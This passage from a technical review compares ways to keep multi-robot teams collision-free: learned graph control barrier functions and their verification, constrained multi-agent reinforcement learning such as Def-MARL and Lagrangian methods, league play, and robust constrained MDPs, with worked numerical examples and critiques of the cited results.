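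If the horizon is too short, the procedure can label a state safe even when a collision is unavoidable. For all the robots that can't change velocity instantly, Zhang and colleagues used 32 steps, or 0.96 seconds at the time step they report for most of them. That would be too short for a delivery robot that drives at 1 metre per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and has 0.9 metres of free floor ahead. The robot needs 1 metre to stop, so it will hit the obstacle after about 1.4 seconds. But it covers only 0.73 metres in 0.96 seconds, so the procedure would label its state safe. In a two-dimensional task with acceleration control, cutting the horizon to 4 steps lowered the safety rate, the share of agents that avoid every collision. Varying the horizon between 8 and 32 steps made little difference.

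The barrier part of the loss resembles that of Qin and colleagues, with the new labels in place of starting and dangerous states, and the rate condition applied to every sample. The larger change is in the term that makes the policy pursue its goal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctrl},i}=\eta\,\big\|\pi(z_i)-\pi_{\text{QP},i}(\bar x)\big\|$$

Here $z_i$ is what robot $i$ observes, $\bar x$ is the state of the whole team, and $\eta$ is a weight. The target $\pi_{\text{QP}}$ comes from a quadratic program that finds the safe commands closest to the nominal controller's. The program is like that of a safety filter, but it is solved for all robots at once with the latest version of $h$.

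The shelf example shows why it helps to imitate the quadratic program instead of the nominal controller. One metre from the shelf, the nominal controller outputs 1 metre per second, but the safe limit is 0.5. A policy trained to imitate the nominal controller is penalised both for exceeding 0.5 and for differing from 1, so some loss always remains. The loss is lowest at 0.5 if the safety penalty has the larger weight, and at 1, which is unsafe, if the imitation penalty does. The quadratic program outputs 0.5, so a policy that imitates it can bring both penalties to zero whatever their weights.

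The program needs the state of every robot and takes too long to solve for a large team, so GCBF+ solves it only during training. Afterwards, each robot runs its own 1.5-megabyte copy of the policy on local observations. If the program has no solution during training, the algorithm relaxes the safety conditions, with a high penalty for doing so. Zhang and colleagues note that the program has a solution at the sampled states once the barrier loss reaches zero.

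### What the theorem promises and what it needs

The main theoretical result covers teams of any size. Let $\mathcal S_N$ be the set of collision-free states of $N$ robots, and let $\mathcal C_N$ be the set of states in which $h\ge 0$ for every robot. Suppose that $h$ is a GCBF and that $\mathcal C_N$ lies inside $\mathcal S_N$ for every $N$. Then for any $N$, and for commands that vary smoothly enough with the state,

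$$\bar x(0)\in\mathcal C_N\ \text{ and }\ \dot h_i+\alpha(h_i)\ge 0\ \text{ for every robot } i \text{ at all times}\ \Longrightarrow\ \bar x(t)\in\mathcal S_N\ \text{ for all } t\ge 0$$

If every robot $i$ starts with a non-negative barrier value $h_i$ and the team always satisfies the rate condition, no robot ever collides. The proof divides time into intervals during which no robot's neighbourhood changes. Within each interval, the rate condition keeps every $h_i$ non-negative, as for an ordinary control barrier function (CBF). Because $h_i$ is continuous when a neighbour enters or leaves, it is still non-negative at the start of the next interval, and the same argument applies again. The earlier version of the method certified only a fixed team size.

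The reasoning is sound, but its premises are disputed. The rate condition must hold in every state, including neighbourhoods far more crowded than any in training. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, the sensing radius is five times the minimum distance between robot centres, so a robot on a flat floor can have 60 others in range without any two touching. Their training teams had 8 robots, so no robot had more than 7 others in range during training. Training on a small team therefore doesn't establish that the network is a certificate, even though a certificate would carry over to a larger team.

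The rate $\dot h_i$ also depends on the commands of robot $i$'s neighbours, and those depend on the neighbours' own neighbours, which may be up to $2R$ away. Robot $i$ can't observe the ones outside its sensing radius $R$, so its policy has to choose commands that work for every possible arrangement of them.

Every robot must also start in the certified set, which is smaller than the set of collision-free states. A fleet switched on in a crowded loading bay may start outside it. A robot can also leave the set when something suddenly appears nearby. The proof assumes that nodes move continuously and therefore enter a neighbourhood at distance $R$. But when a person steps out from behind a shelf, a laser beam that had reached the far wall now ends a metre away. The new node appears well inside the sensing radius, and $h$ may drop below zero at once.

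All agents must also comply with the condition. Zhang and colleagues explain that a robot's condition holds at run time if the others follow the same policy as in training. They tested one exception on small Crazyflie drones, with a person unpredictably moving a drone on a tripod among the others. The flying drones avoided it, although training had included no such obstacle. It had the same size and top speed as the flying drones, so the test is only weak evidence that they would avoid a different kind of obstacle, such as a forklift.

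Finally, the definition of a GCBF requires that some policy within the actuator limits satisfy the condition everywhere. A learned barrier can help here in a way that pairwise formulas can't, because it can give a low value to a whole arrangement of robots, such as the one that puts the middle robot in the narrow aisle. The team would then have to avoid that arrangement before it arose. Whether a particular trained network does this has to be tested.

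If all the premises held, the theorem would rule out collisions. In the tests with more than 1,000 agents, the safety rate was over 80% but below 100%, so at least one premise failed for some agents. Some collisions may also come from simulating in discrete steps, since the theorem assumes continuous time. Zhang and colleagues write that formally verifying the learned networks is difficult, if not impossible.

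### Verifying a learned barrier

Researchers who verify neural CBFs reply that a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so software can check its properties over whole regions instead of at samples. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) describes several such methods. One applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions, so the verifier can check those regions exactly. Another method takes a box of states and calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output there. If the lower bound on $\dot h+\alpha(h)$ under a suitable command is non-negative, every state in the box passes. If not, the verifier can split the box and try again. A third limits how fast the network and its derivatives can change, so that a margin at one sampled state covers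 a small region around it.

These methods do cover the states between samples, but according to Bhave and Khound, each verifies one barrier for one fixed environment, and any change to the environment means retraining and verifying again. Verification also becomes harder as neighbourhoods grow. If a verifier divides each input into ten intervals, one robot's position and velocity on a flat floor are four numbers, which makes 10,000 boxes to check. The relative positions and velocities of seven neighbours are 28 numbers, which makes $10^{28}$. Verifiers can reduce the work by splitting boxes only where necessary, but the growth is hard to avoid. Bhave and Khound note that neither the barriers of Qin and colleagues nor GCBF+ has been formally verified.

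### Using symmetry to cover more states

Many of these states differ only by a shift or rotation. If the delivery robots, their goals and the shelves all rotate by 90 degrees, the correct commands rotate with them. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) builds this property into GCBF+. Its barrier is invariant, meaning its value stays the same when the whole scene shifts or rotates. Its policy is equivariant, meaning its commands rotate with the scene. Gravity gives drones fewer symmetries than objects in empty space, but shifts and rotations about the vertical axis remain.

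The construction works with almost any network. For each robot, it first rewrites the neighbourhood in that robot's own frame of reference. An ordinary network then computes an output, and the method rotates the output back:

$$f(g,x)=\psi_g\big[\,q(\phi_{g^{-1}}[x])\,\big]$$

Here $g$ is the robot's position and heading, $x$ is the neighbourhood, $q$ is the ordinary network, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ shift or rotate the inputs and outputs. This construction makes the symmetry exact, so the network doesn't have to learn it from examples.

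Bousias and colleagues prove that if the barrier condition holds in one state, it holds in every shifted or rotated copy, so a head-on encounter in training covers all headings. They also argue that requiring the barrier to be invariant loses no generality, because averaging any valid barrier over all rotations produces an invariant one. That argument seems to need a single command that works for all the rotated copies at once, and the proof doesn't show that one exists.

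Symmetry reduces the number of different encounters to learn, but it doesn't make an encounter with twenty neighbours equivalent to one with seven. In a simulation with 64 drones, the success rate (reaching the goal without a collision) was 98.5% with symmetry and 96.5% for GCBF+ without it. When Bousias and colleagues added symmetry to the older version of GCBF+, the success rate fell from 87.5% to 83.4%. The benefit of symmetry therefore depends on the rest of the training method.

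### Reusing one barrier for every obstacle

Another way to shrink the problem is to learn a barrier for one robot and one obstacle, and apply it to each obstacle in turn. *CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) does this for moving obstacles. It first calculates, for a grid of relative positions and headings, the smallest distance that the robot can guarantee if the obstacle makes the worst moves its own limits allow. A network then approximates the result in the form $h=\ell-\rho$, where $\ell$ is zero or negative in collision states and the learned part $\rho$ can't be negative. The barrier is therefore never positive in a collision state, even if the network is badly trained. The rate condition isn't guaranteed, because it still depends on how good the approximation is.

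For several obstacles, the method takes a smooth version of the minimum:

$$h=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-\beta h_k}$$

where $h_k$ is the barrier for obstacle $k$ and $\beta$ controls the smoothing. Suppose $\beta=10$ and two obstacles both have $h_k=0.3$. The combined value is 0.23, and if a third obstacle with the same value appears, it drops abruptly to 0.19. An obstacle that appears far away, with $h_k=2$, changes almost nothing. Derajić and colleagues acknowledge the discontinuity and recommend a sensor with a long enough range to limit it.

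Such reuse is valid only if the relative coordinates contain enough information. A delivery robot that describes an obstacle by its distance alone can't predict how driving forward will change that distance, because the answer depends on where the obstacle is relative to its heading. If it adds the angle $\theta$ between its heading and the obstacle, forward speed $v$ changes the distance at the rate $-v\cos\theta$, and the speed and turning rate determine how $\theta$ changes. The coordinates then determine their own evolution. Bhave and Khound call this property closure and write it as

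$$\dot z=F(z,u)$$

where $z$ is the list of relative coordinates and $u$ is the command. They also allow some information to be missing, as long as $z$ limits what it could be. The missing part is a residual $\xi$ from a set $\Xi(z)$, and the barrier $h_1$ has to satisfy

$$\min_{\xi\in\Xi(z)}\ \max_{u}\ \nabla h_1(z)^{\top}F(z,u,\xi)+\alpha h_1(z)\ \ge 0$$

at all values of $z$ close to the boundary of the safe set. For every possible value of the missing information, in other words, some command must satisfy the condition. If a verifier confirms this over a region of $z$, and $h_1$ is negative there whenever the robot is too close to the obstacle, both properties hold for every obstacle in every layout. The robot then stays safe until its coordinates leave that region, provided that one command satisfies the conditions for all obstacles together.

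Before training, designers can check whether $z$ contains too few independent quantities for symmetry alone to guarantee closure. The minimum is the number of variables in the robot's state plus the number that describe the obstacle, minus the number of independent symmetries. A simple aircraft that moves in a vertical plane has six state variables. A round obstacle adds three, and shifts in two directions remove two, so the minimum is seven.

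Bhave and Khound tried describing this aircraft with only six coordinates, which leave out the obstacle's direction. An aircraft that descends towards an obstacle can brake with its engine, but one that climbs towards it can only cut thrust and let gravity slow it. If full thrust is three times the aircraft's weight, stopping from 5 metres per second takes 0.64 metres on the way down and 1.28 on the way up. Without the direction, the barrier has the same value in both cases, so a barrier that suits the descent would let a climbing aircraft come too close, and in their experiments the aircraft did penetrate obstacles. A quadrotor with a 12-variable state needs twelve coordinates, and with only nine the barrier condition failed near hover. Twelve coordinates in the quadrotor's own frame closed exactly, and Bhave and Khound used the resulting barrier on new maps without retraining.

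The test is only a guide. Coordinates that fail it can still be valid if the residual accounts for what is missing, and Bhave and Khound give an exact formula for a simple vehicle with direct control of its acceleration. Passing the test also doesn't rule out ambiguities, such as whether an aircraft is drifting left or right.

The result also applies less widely in practice than "every layout" suggests. Bhave and Khound checked their trained barriers statistically, on sampled boxes and states, and their controller includes extra safeguards for discrete time steps that the theory doesn't cover. The theorem's obstacles are fixed spheres, whereas other robots move according to their own commands, which would at least have to be added to the missing information. The theorem also assumes that the single command for all obstacles exists, so it doesn't resolve the conflict in the narrow aisle.

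### When the dynamics are unknown

GCBF+ needs a model of the robot and a nominal controller that reaches the goal. Engineers may have neither for tasks such as several robots pushing a heavy object together. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces DGPPO, an extension that learns from simulated experience alone.

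It obtains the barrier from a prediction. Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, negative in unsafe states. For a fixed policy, define $V(x)$ as the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robots follow that policy from $x$ onwards. (The paper uses the opposite sign.) If $V(x)\ge 0$, the policy stays safe from there. One step later, the minimum covers the same future minus its first moment, so $V$ can't have fallen. It therefore satisfies the discrete version of the barrier condition,

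$$V(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-a)\,V(x_k)$$

with $0<a<1$, for any state with $V(x_k)\ge 0$. At $a=0.3$, the value in the experiments, a robot may give up at most 30% of its margin in one step. To estimate $V$, the algorithm only has to run the policy and record the smallest margin, so it needs no equations for the dynamics.

Training then improves the policy by reinforcement learning. Each update improves task performance where the policy satisfies the barrier condition and reduces the violation where it doesn't. Reinforcement learning explores by adding randomness to the commands, but the argument about $V$ applies only to a policy without randomness. DGPPO therefore collects a second set of runs without the added randomness, which doubles the simulation required. When Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the second set by learning $V$ from the random runs, both safety and task performance got worse.

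The discrete version also handles neighbours more simply, because the proof compares one time step with the next and the barrier no longer has to be smooth at the sensing radius. The condition must still hold across the step in which a neighbour appears, and DGPPO again relies on attention weights that decrease with distance.

To use $V$ as a local barrier, Zhang and colleagues assume that each robot can calculate its value of $V$ from its own observations. This assumption is strong because $V$ depends on the whole future. Two robots may both observe an empty neighbourhood, but if only one meets a crowd ten seconds later, their values of $V$ can differ.

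In seven simulated tasks with three agents, DGPPO kept the safety rate close to 100% with the same settings, while the rival methods needed different settings for different tasks. Replacing the learned barrier with a hand-written one lowered the safety rate by about 15% in one task. Safety also remained high with five and seven agents, but Zhang and colleagues trained new policies for those teams, so the results don't show whether policies transfer from a small team to a large one.

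## The case for constrained training on varied conditions

Certificates and safety filters usually rely on a model of the robot, and for many machines nobody has an accurate one. A walking robot's feet stick and slip, liquid sloshes in a half-full bin, and the downwash from one drone pushes on the drone below it. A simulator can roughly imitate such effects even when nobody can write them as equations simple enough for a quadratic program. Researchers who favour constrained training therefore build the safety limit into the learning problem and train the policy in many simulated worlds, with different loads, floors, partners and team sizes. Every simulated world is wrong somewhere, but a policy that stays within its limit in thousands of them can't rely on the details of any one, so it has a fair chance of staying within the limit in a real warehouse too.

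Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, point out that a policy filtered for safety after training may no longer serve the team's goal, and that the robots can end up in deadlock. Robots trained with the constraint can learn to take turns at a narrow passage. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that robots will learn to share space safely through demanding interaction with others, not through isolated safety constraints.

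### Randomised worlds and their average

Engineers usually create variety through domain randomisation. They set a range for each physical parameter, and the simulator draws new values from those ranges during training. For their racing drones, Geles and colleagues varied thrust, torque, drag and inertia by up to 10% in either direction and mass by up to 5%, and added command delays of up to 40 milliseconds. Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with random pushes, floor friction, joint-sensor errors and errors in its estimated centre of mass. Both teams then ran their policies on real robots without further training.

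A constraint can apply to such a collection of worlds in two ways. Let $C(\pi,w)$ be the expected safety cost of policy $\pi$ in world $w$, $p$ the distribution from which the simulator draws worlds, and $\xi$ the limit:

$$\text{on average: }\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[C(\pi,w)\big]\le \xi \qquad\qquad \text{in each world: }\ C(\pi,w)\le \xi\ \text{ for every } w$$

An ordinary CMDP algorithm enforces the first condition, because it estimates cost by averaging over episodes, and each episode may take place in a different world. As with the crowded aisles, the average can meet the limit even if the policy is unsafe in a few worlds. Suppose the delivery robot averages 30 unsafe steps per delivery in the 2% of worlds where its bin is heavy, and 0.2 everywhere else. The overall average is $0.02\times 30+0.98\times 0.2\approx 0.8$, which meets a limit of 1. Applying that limit to the average over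 the worst 5% of worlds would rule out this policy, since that average is about 12. The framework of Mestres and colleagues allows limits of this general kind, although their experiments didn't use one.

The stricter condition reduces performance. In the earlier braking example, a robot that can't detect whether its bin is heavy would have to keep to the loaded robot's speed limit even when empty. A policy with memory can recover some of the lost speed, because the robot's response to earlier commands reveals the load.

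Training can't cover every world either. If one world in a thousand is dangerous, 1,000 random draws have about a 37% chance of including no dangerous worlds.

### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The simplest way to bring safety into training is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but someone has to choose the penalty's weight. Mestres and colleagues tried this on the humanoid's squatting task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the right weight, PPO was about as safe and effective as their constrained method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. On their drone, larger penalties made training unstable.

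The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight automatically. If $J(\pi)$ is the task cost, such as delivery time, and $C(\pi)$ is the safety cost, the method solves

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-\xi\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-\xi)\}$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight, and $\eta$ scales its updates. $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. For example, with a limit of 1 unsafe step per delivery, $\lambda$ rises by $2\eta$ if the policy averages 3 unsafe steps and falls by $0.6\eta$ if it averages 0.4.

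Automatic adjustment of the penalty weight $\lambda$ fails when the limit is zero. The safety cost $C(\pi)$ can't be negative, so $\lambda$ can never fall. If its learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1 and the cost averages half an unsafe step across 1,000 updates, $\lambda$ rises by 50. Later the policy may violate the constraint only once in a hundred deliveries, but $\lambda$ stays high, so each violation causes a very large update to the network. Zhang and colleagues identify this as why multi-agent Lagrangian training becomes unstable when engineers demand zero violations. They also found that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a leading method of this type, sets $\eta$ to $10^{-7}$. At that rate $\lambda$ hardly moves from its starting value, so the engineer again has to guess the weight.

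Mestres and colleagues avoid the multiplier by treating each training update much as a safety filter treats a command. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $V(\theta)=C-\xi$ the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit. The update direction is

$$\Delta^*=\arg\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta+\nabla J(\theta)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\Delta\|^2\le-\alpha V(\theta)$$

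where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The program picks the direction nearest to the one that would improve the task fastest, as long as safety cost doesn't rise too quickly towards its limit. If the policy is already over the limit, the direction has to bring the cost down. Over five training runs on the squatting task, the method was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO and performed the task about equally well.

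Mestres and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the policy stays close to its limit throughout training if each update uses enough simulated episodes. By their formula, training a network with 100,000 parameters would take about 1.4 billion episodes per update to keep estimation errors within 0.05 with 99% probability, assuming the sampled quantities never exceed 1. They acknowledge that their experiments didn't meet this requirement or the condition on step size, so the proof doesn't cover the policies they ran on real robots.

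### A cost budget in place of a multiplier

Def-MARL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, removes the multiplier in a different way. It requires every agent to be safe at every step, and it rewrites the problem in what mathematicians call epigraph form. The idea is to introduce a budget $z$ for the task cost and look for the smallest budget that a safe policy can meet:

$$\min_{z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\pi}\ \max\{\,h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\,\}\le 0$$

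In this formula $h(\pi)$ is the worst safety violation at any time, which is zero or negative if the robots stay safe. (A CBF uses the opposite sign.) Suppose $J$ is the delivery time and the fastest safe route takes 26 seconds. With a budget of 20 seconds, every policy is either unsafe or late, so the larger of the two terms stays above zero. With a budget of 30 seconds, the 26-second route satisfies both conditions. The smallest workable budget is 26 seconds, which is also the solution to the original problem.

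During training, the algorithm draws budgets at random and trains a single policy that receives the budget $z$ as an extra input. When the budget is generous, the safety term is larger than the cost term and the update reduces violations; when it is tight, the update reduces the task cost. Because $z$ is subtracted rather than multiplied, a large $z$ doesn't produce a large update. The budget also shrinks as the robot uses it, so a robot that starts with 30 seconds has 26 left after four seconds.

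The robots choose the budget while they run. Each robot $i$ has a second network that predicts its own worst future violation from its local observation and a proposed budget. A one-dimensional search then finds $z_i$, the smallest budget for which the prediction is safe. Zhang and colleagues prove that the right budget for the whole team is the largest $z_i$, which comes from the robot in the most difficult situation, provided that no two budgets lead to the same cost.

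In theory, the connected robots must exchange their values of $z_i$ to find the largest. Zhang and colleagues switched this exchange off in their main experiments because it made little difference. Across six simulated tasks with three agents, the safety rate was 97.9% to 99.0% without it and 96.9% to 99.0% with it.

Errors in the learned predictions mattered more. In a task where three agents spread out along a line, Def-MARL's safety rate was 93.4% when the search accepted any budget with a predicted violation of zero or less. Requiring the largest safety margin tested raised the rate to 100% and increased the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127. Part of Def-MARL's safety therefore comes from a margin that engineers set by hand.

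### How well Def-MARL performed

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks. In six, agents move on a flat surface among three obstacles, for example to reach goals, hold a formation or pass through a corridor. In the other two, several agents control different joints of one or two running robots, which must not hit a moving wall. They compared Def-MARL with MAPPO-Lagrangian and with a version of InforMARL, a graph neural network method, that penalizes violations. They ran each baseline with several weights on violations.

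Def-MARL used the same settings throughout and had the best combination of safety and task performance in every task. The baselines with low weights performed the tasks well but often broke the safety constraint. Those with high weights were about as safe as Def-MARL but much worse at the task, and in the corridor their agents ignored the goals. These results come from three training runs per method and tests from 32 starting positions, which is enough to show a clear pattern but not to measure how often rare failures occur.

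They then ran a policy trained with 8 agents on larger teams. The safety rate was 99.8% with 32 agents, 99.6% with 128 and 99.5% with 512. These rates are high, but 0.5% of 512 is between two and three unsafe agents per run, and the researchers kept the density the same to avoid a change in distribution. Training didn't go beyond 16 agents because the graphics processor ran out of memory.

Experiments on real Crazyflie drones compared Def-MARL with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion using a model of the robot. In the first task, three drones had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. Def-MARL succeeded in all 16 trials. A central MPC planner never succeeded until each drone was assigned a goal, and then it succeeded in 87.5% of trials. A version of MPC in which each drone planned for itself succeeded in 62.5%, also with assigned goals.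 Seven drones using Def-MARL succeeded in all nine trials in the same space. In the second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close to it. Def-MARL and central MPC were each safe in all 16 trials, but the target was out of sight for an average of 86 time steps with Def-MARL and 206 with central MPC.

Sixteen successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%, at the 95% confidence level. Def-MARL also doesn't account for noise, disturbances or communication delays. Its results support strict constraints in training, but they provide little evidence of how the policy would perform on a robot that handles differently.

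### Larger teams and distant robots

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) combines a graph neural network with a training method that keeps the whole team within its limits. In this method, SS-MARL, agents exchange messages over the graph in two rounds, so each one also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours. The policy then weights the messages by importance and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

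SS-MARL updates the agents one after another. Each agent looks for the policy change that most improves the team's reward, given the changes earlier agents have just made. The change must keep the agent's own expected cost below a limit and its policy close to the old one. Because the calculation is approximate, an update can exceed the cost limit. The algorithm then takes a recovery step that reduces only cost, regardless of reward. If an agent breaks several constraints at once, the worst violation gets the most weight. For example, excesses of 2 and 1 get weights of about 73% and 27%.

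In simulated navigation, Du and colleagues trained three agents with a limit of one expected collision per agent in each 100-step episode. They then tested the policy with up to 96 agents, enlarging the area with the team to keep the density constant. All agents reached their goals in more than 90% of episodes, and each agent had fewer than five collisions on average. The test episodes were twice as long as the training episodes, so the equivalent limit would be two collisions per agent. An average below five doesn't show whether the policy met that limit. Success in this test only required arrival, so a team of 96 could succeed with hundreds of collisions.

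Training directly on larger teams was difficult. When Du and colleagues trained SS-MARL with nine agents, all nine arrived in only 3% of episodes, compared with 100% for three agents. These tests allowed less time than those with 96 agents, so the comparison is rough, but the result helps explain why researchers train policies on small teams and hope they transfer to larger ones.

To make the related training problem smaller, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent learn only from others within $\kappa$ links of it in the network. They prove that agents that update in sequence this way can still improve the team's reward and meet the constraints, and they bound how much this truncation leaves out. The argument depends on how fast influence fades with distance. If a robot's influence halves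 with each link, everything beyond five links accounts for about 3% of the total. That rate seems plausible in an open hall, but in a single-file aisle a robot's influence hardly fades, because one that stops can hold up every robot behind it.

Training can also vary team size directly, and *ADAPT*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, describes several ways to do this. MATTAR alternates between fixed team sizes, REFIL repeatedly splits a team into random smaller groups, and FlickerFusion randomly removes objects from what the agents observe. These techniques prepare a policy for different team sizes, but the problem as *ADAPT* defines it has only a shared reward and no separate safety constraint.

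### A league of partners

Robots that learn together can come to depend on one another's habits, as the two delivery robots in the braking example did. Geles and colleagues trained four racing drones in the same simulated races, each with its own network. The drones avoided one another almost perfectly because they had settled on different racing lines. But when four copies of any one of these policies raced together, they flew only about 60% of the race on average before a crash ended it.

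Their remedy is league play, a method that game-playing systems had used before. One policy learns against opponents from a varied population. In 75% of cases, the opponents are earlier versions of the policy, saved every 100 training rounds. Newer versions appear more often, but the oldest still appear occasionally so that the policy doesn't forget how to deal with them. The other opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these trained alone for speed and ignore everyone else, and sixteen come from groups that trained together.

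Like the learned barriers, the policy accepts any number of opponents in any order. Its encoder weights their relative positions and velocities in four different ways and combines the results into a summary of fixed length. When Geles and colleagues replaced the encoder with a list of ten slots and filled any empty slots with zeros, performance fell sharply and the drones crashed into gates more often than into one another.

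In 64,000 simulated four-drone races against mixed opponents, the league policy completed more of the race than any other policy and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap, compared with 4.93 for policies trained alone. A policy trained only against its own past versions completed about 80% and averaged 5.06 seconds. The mixed opponents included policies trained alone and policies trained in groups, the same types as in the league's pool, so the result is good evidence that variety helps against familiar kinds of opponent but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. Completion fell to 56% in races with eight drones.

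Geles and colleagues use league play without a safety constraint. Their reward penalises flying within 20 centimetres of an opponent and penalises collisions, with a larger penalty at higher impact speeds. They chose the penalty weight by comparing lap times with completion rates, and the chosen weight gave a completion rate of just over 89%. Such a trade-off may suit a race. In a warehouse, the engineers would need to set the acceptable collision rate first and then train for speed within that limit. League play is compatible with this approach, since a CMDP or Def-MARL could use the same varied partners.

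### Conditions that nobody varied

Varying the training conditions helps mainly with the kinds of variation that engineers include. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different kind of robot, an arm controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers trained one such model in simulation with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds, for 441 combinations. On the real arm, the model picked up and placed an object in only 10.9% of trials.

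A model trained only on a few dozen real demonstrations had a success rate of 71.9%. Adding 1,000 visually altered copies of the demonstrations gave 67.2%, so more visual variety didn't help there either. Combining real demonstrations with reinforcement learning in simulation gave the best result, 81.3%. These figures measure only task success because the study had no safety constraint, and the purely simulated model was also the only one that had no real data. Still, the results show that hundreds of visual variations can fail to cover whatever differences exist between a simulator and a real table.

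The earlier test of simulated point and car robots just outside their training range supports the same conclusion, though less clearly because it also added obstacles.

Rare combinations of conditions are a problem even within the training range. Geles and colleagues varied six physical factors and collected about 792,000 short stretches of simulated flight. If the factors vary independently and the danger arises only when all six are in the worst tenth of their ranges, one draw in a million produces it. Even with a new draw for every stretch, training would include that combination about once, which would barely affect a constraint on the average.

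Defenders of constrained training reply that no method covers every condition. A certificate depends on the accuracy of its model, and a worst-case guarantee applies only within its stated range. When engineers discover a missing condition, they can often add it to a simulator in an afternoon and retrain, whereas a proof may need new mathematics. A policy may also handle a condition that was absent from training if its effects resemble those of a condition that was included. For example, a weak battery and a heavy load both make a robot slow to accelerate, so training with one can help the policy handle the other.

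The human pilot in the drone races is their best example. No human took part in training, yet when three drones raced against a five-time Swiss champion, they completed 92% of the race on average and never touched his drone. The one-against-one races had a single contact. However, the pilot was usually behind and often crashed on his own, so the drones may have had few close encounters with him.

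Existing studies each test only part of this case. Def-MARL combines strict constraints with large teams but leaves the dynamics unchanged. League play varies both partners and dynamics but relies on penalties. Mestres and colleagues combine a constraint with randomised dynamics, but for one robot at a time. Current simulators could support a combined test, but it would not solve the problem of rare conditions. One answer is adversarial training, which searches for the worst conditions within a chosen range instead of drawing them at random.

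## The case for guaranteeing the worst case within stated limits

Researchers who favour worst-case guarantees want a learned policy to come with stated limits within which it keeps its safety constraint, much as a forklift carries a plate giving the heaviest load it may lift at each height. Engineers would write a list, called an uncertainty set, of the changes the robot must withstand, such as any bin up to 30 kilograms on any floor within a given range of friction. The policy would have to keep its constraint under every combination of these changes, not just typical ones.

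Such a guarantee covers every condition in the uncertainty set, however unlikely. In the drone simulations described earlier, training would include the worst combination of six physical factors about once, but the policy has to handle that combination if it belongs to the set. A site manager can also compare the stated limits with the building before the robots arrive. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) treats the set as part of the robot's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it should work safely.

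### A cost limit under the worst dynamics

The robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP) applies this idea to expected cost. Let $P$ be a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, and let $\mathcal U$ be the uncertainty set of such models. The problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U} J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U} C(\pi,P)\le \xi$$

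where $J$ is the task cost, $C$ is the safety cost and $\xi$ is the limit.

The two maxima can come from different models. Suppose a delivery robot takes 40 seconds per delivery on a rough floor and averages 0.2 unsafe steps. On a smooth floor it takes 30 seconds, but it slides when it brakes and averages 0.9 unsafe steps. The RCMDP takes the worst value of each measure, so it assigns this policy 40 seconds from the rough floor and 0.9 unsafe steps from the smooth floor, although neither floor produces both.

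This makes the optimisation much harder. With one fixed model, an algorithm can add the weighted safety cost to the task cost and minimise the sum. If each unsafe step counts as 10 seconds, the total is 42 on the rough floor and 39 on the smooth one, but the worst task cost and the worst safety cost occur on different floors and add up to 49. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, point out that standard robust methods therefore can't work on the combined cost. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead let a single adversary choose the model that is worst for the weighted sum. In the example, that adversary would choose the rough floor, where the robot is safest, unless each unsafe step counted as more than about 14 seconds.

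Lagrange multipliers are also less reliable here. In an ordinary CMDP, an algorithm can usually fix the best weight first and then optimise the policy without losing anything, a property called strong duality. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, constructed an RCMDP with two states, two actions and one uncertain probability where strong duality fails. They note that a multiplier method might still find the best policy in such a problem, but the usual proof of its success no longer applies.

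Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, found a further obstacle. The update that lowers the task cost under one model can cancel the update that lowers the safety cost under another, and training then stops at a poor policy. They turned to the epigraph form, which Def-MARL also uses:

$$\min_{b}\ b\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\pi}\max\Big\{\max_{P\in\mathcal U}J(\pi,P)-b,\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U}C(\pi,P)-\xi\Big\}\le 0$$

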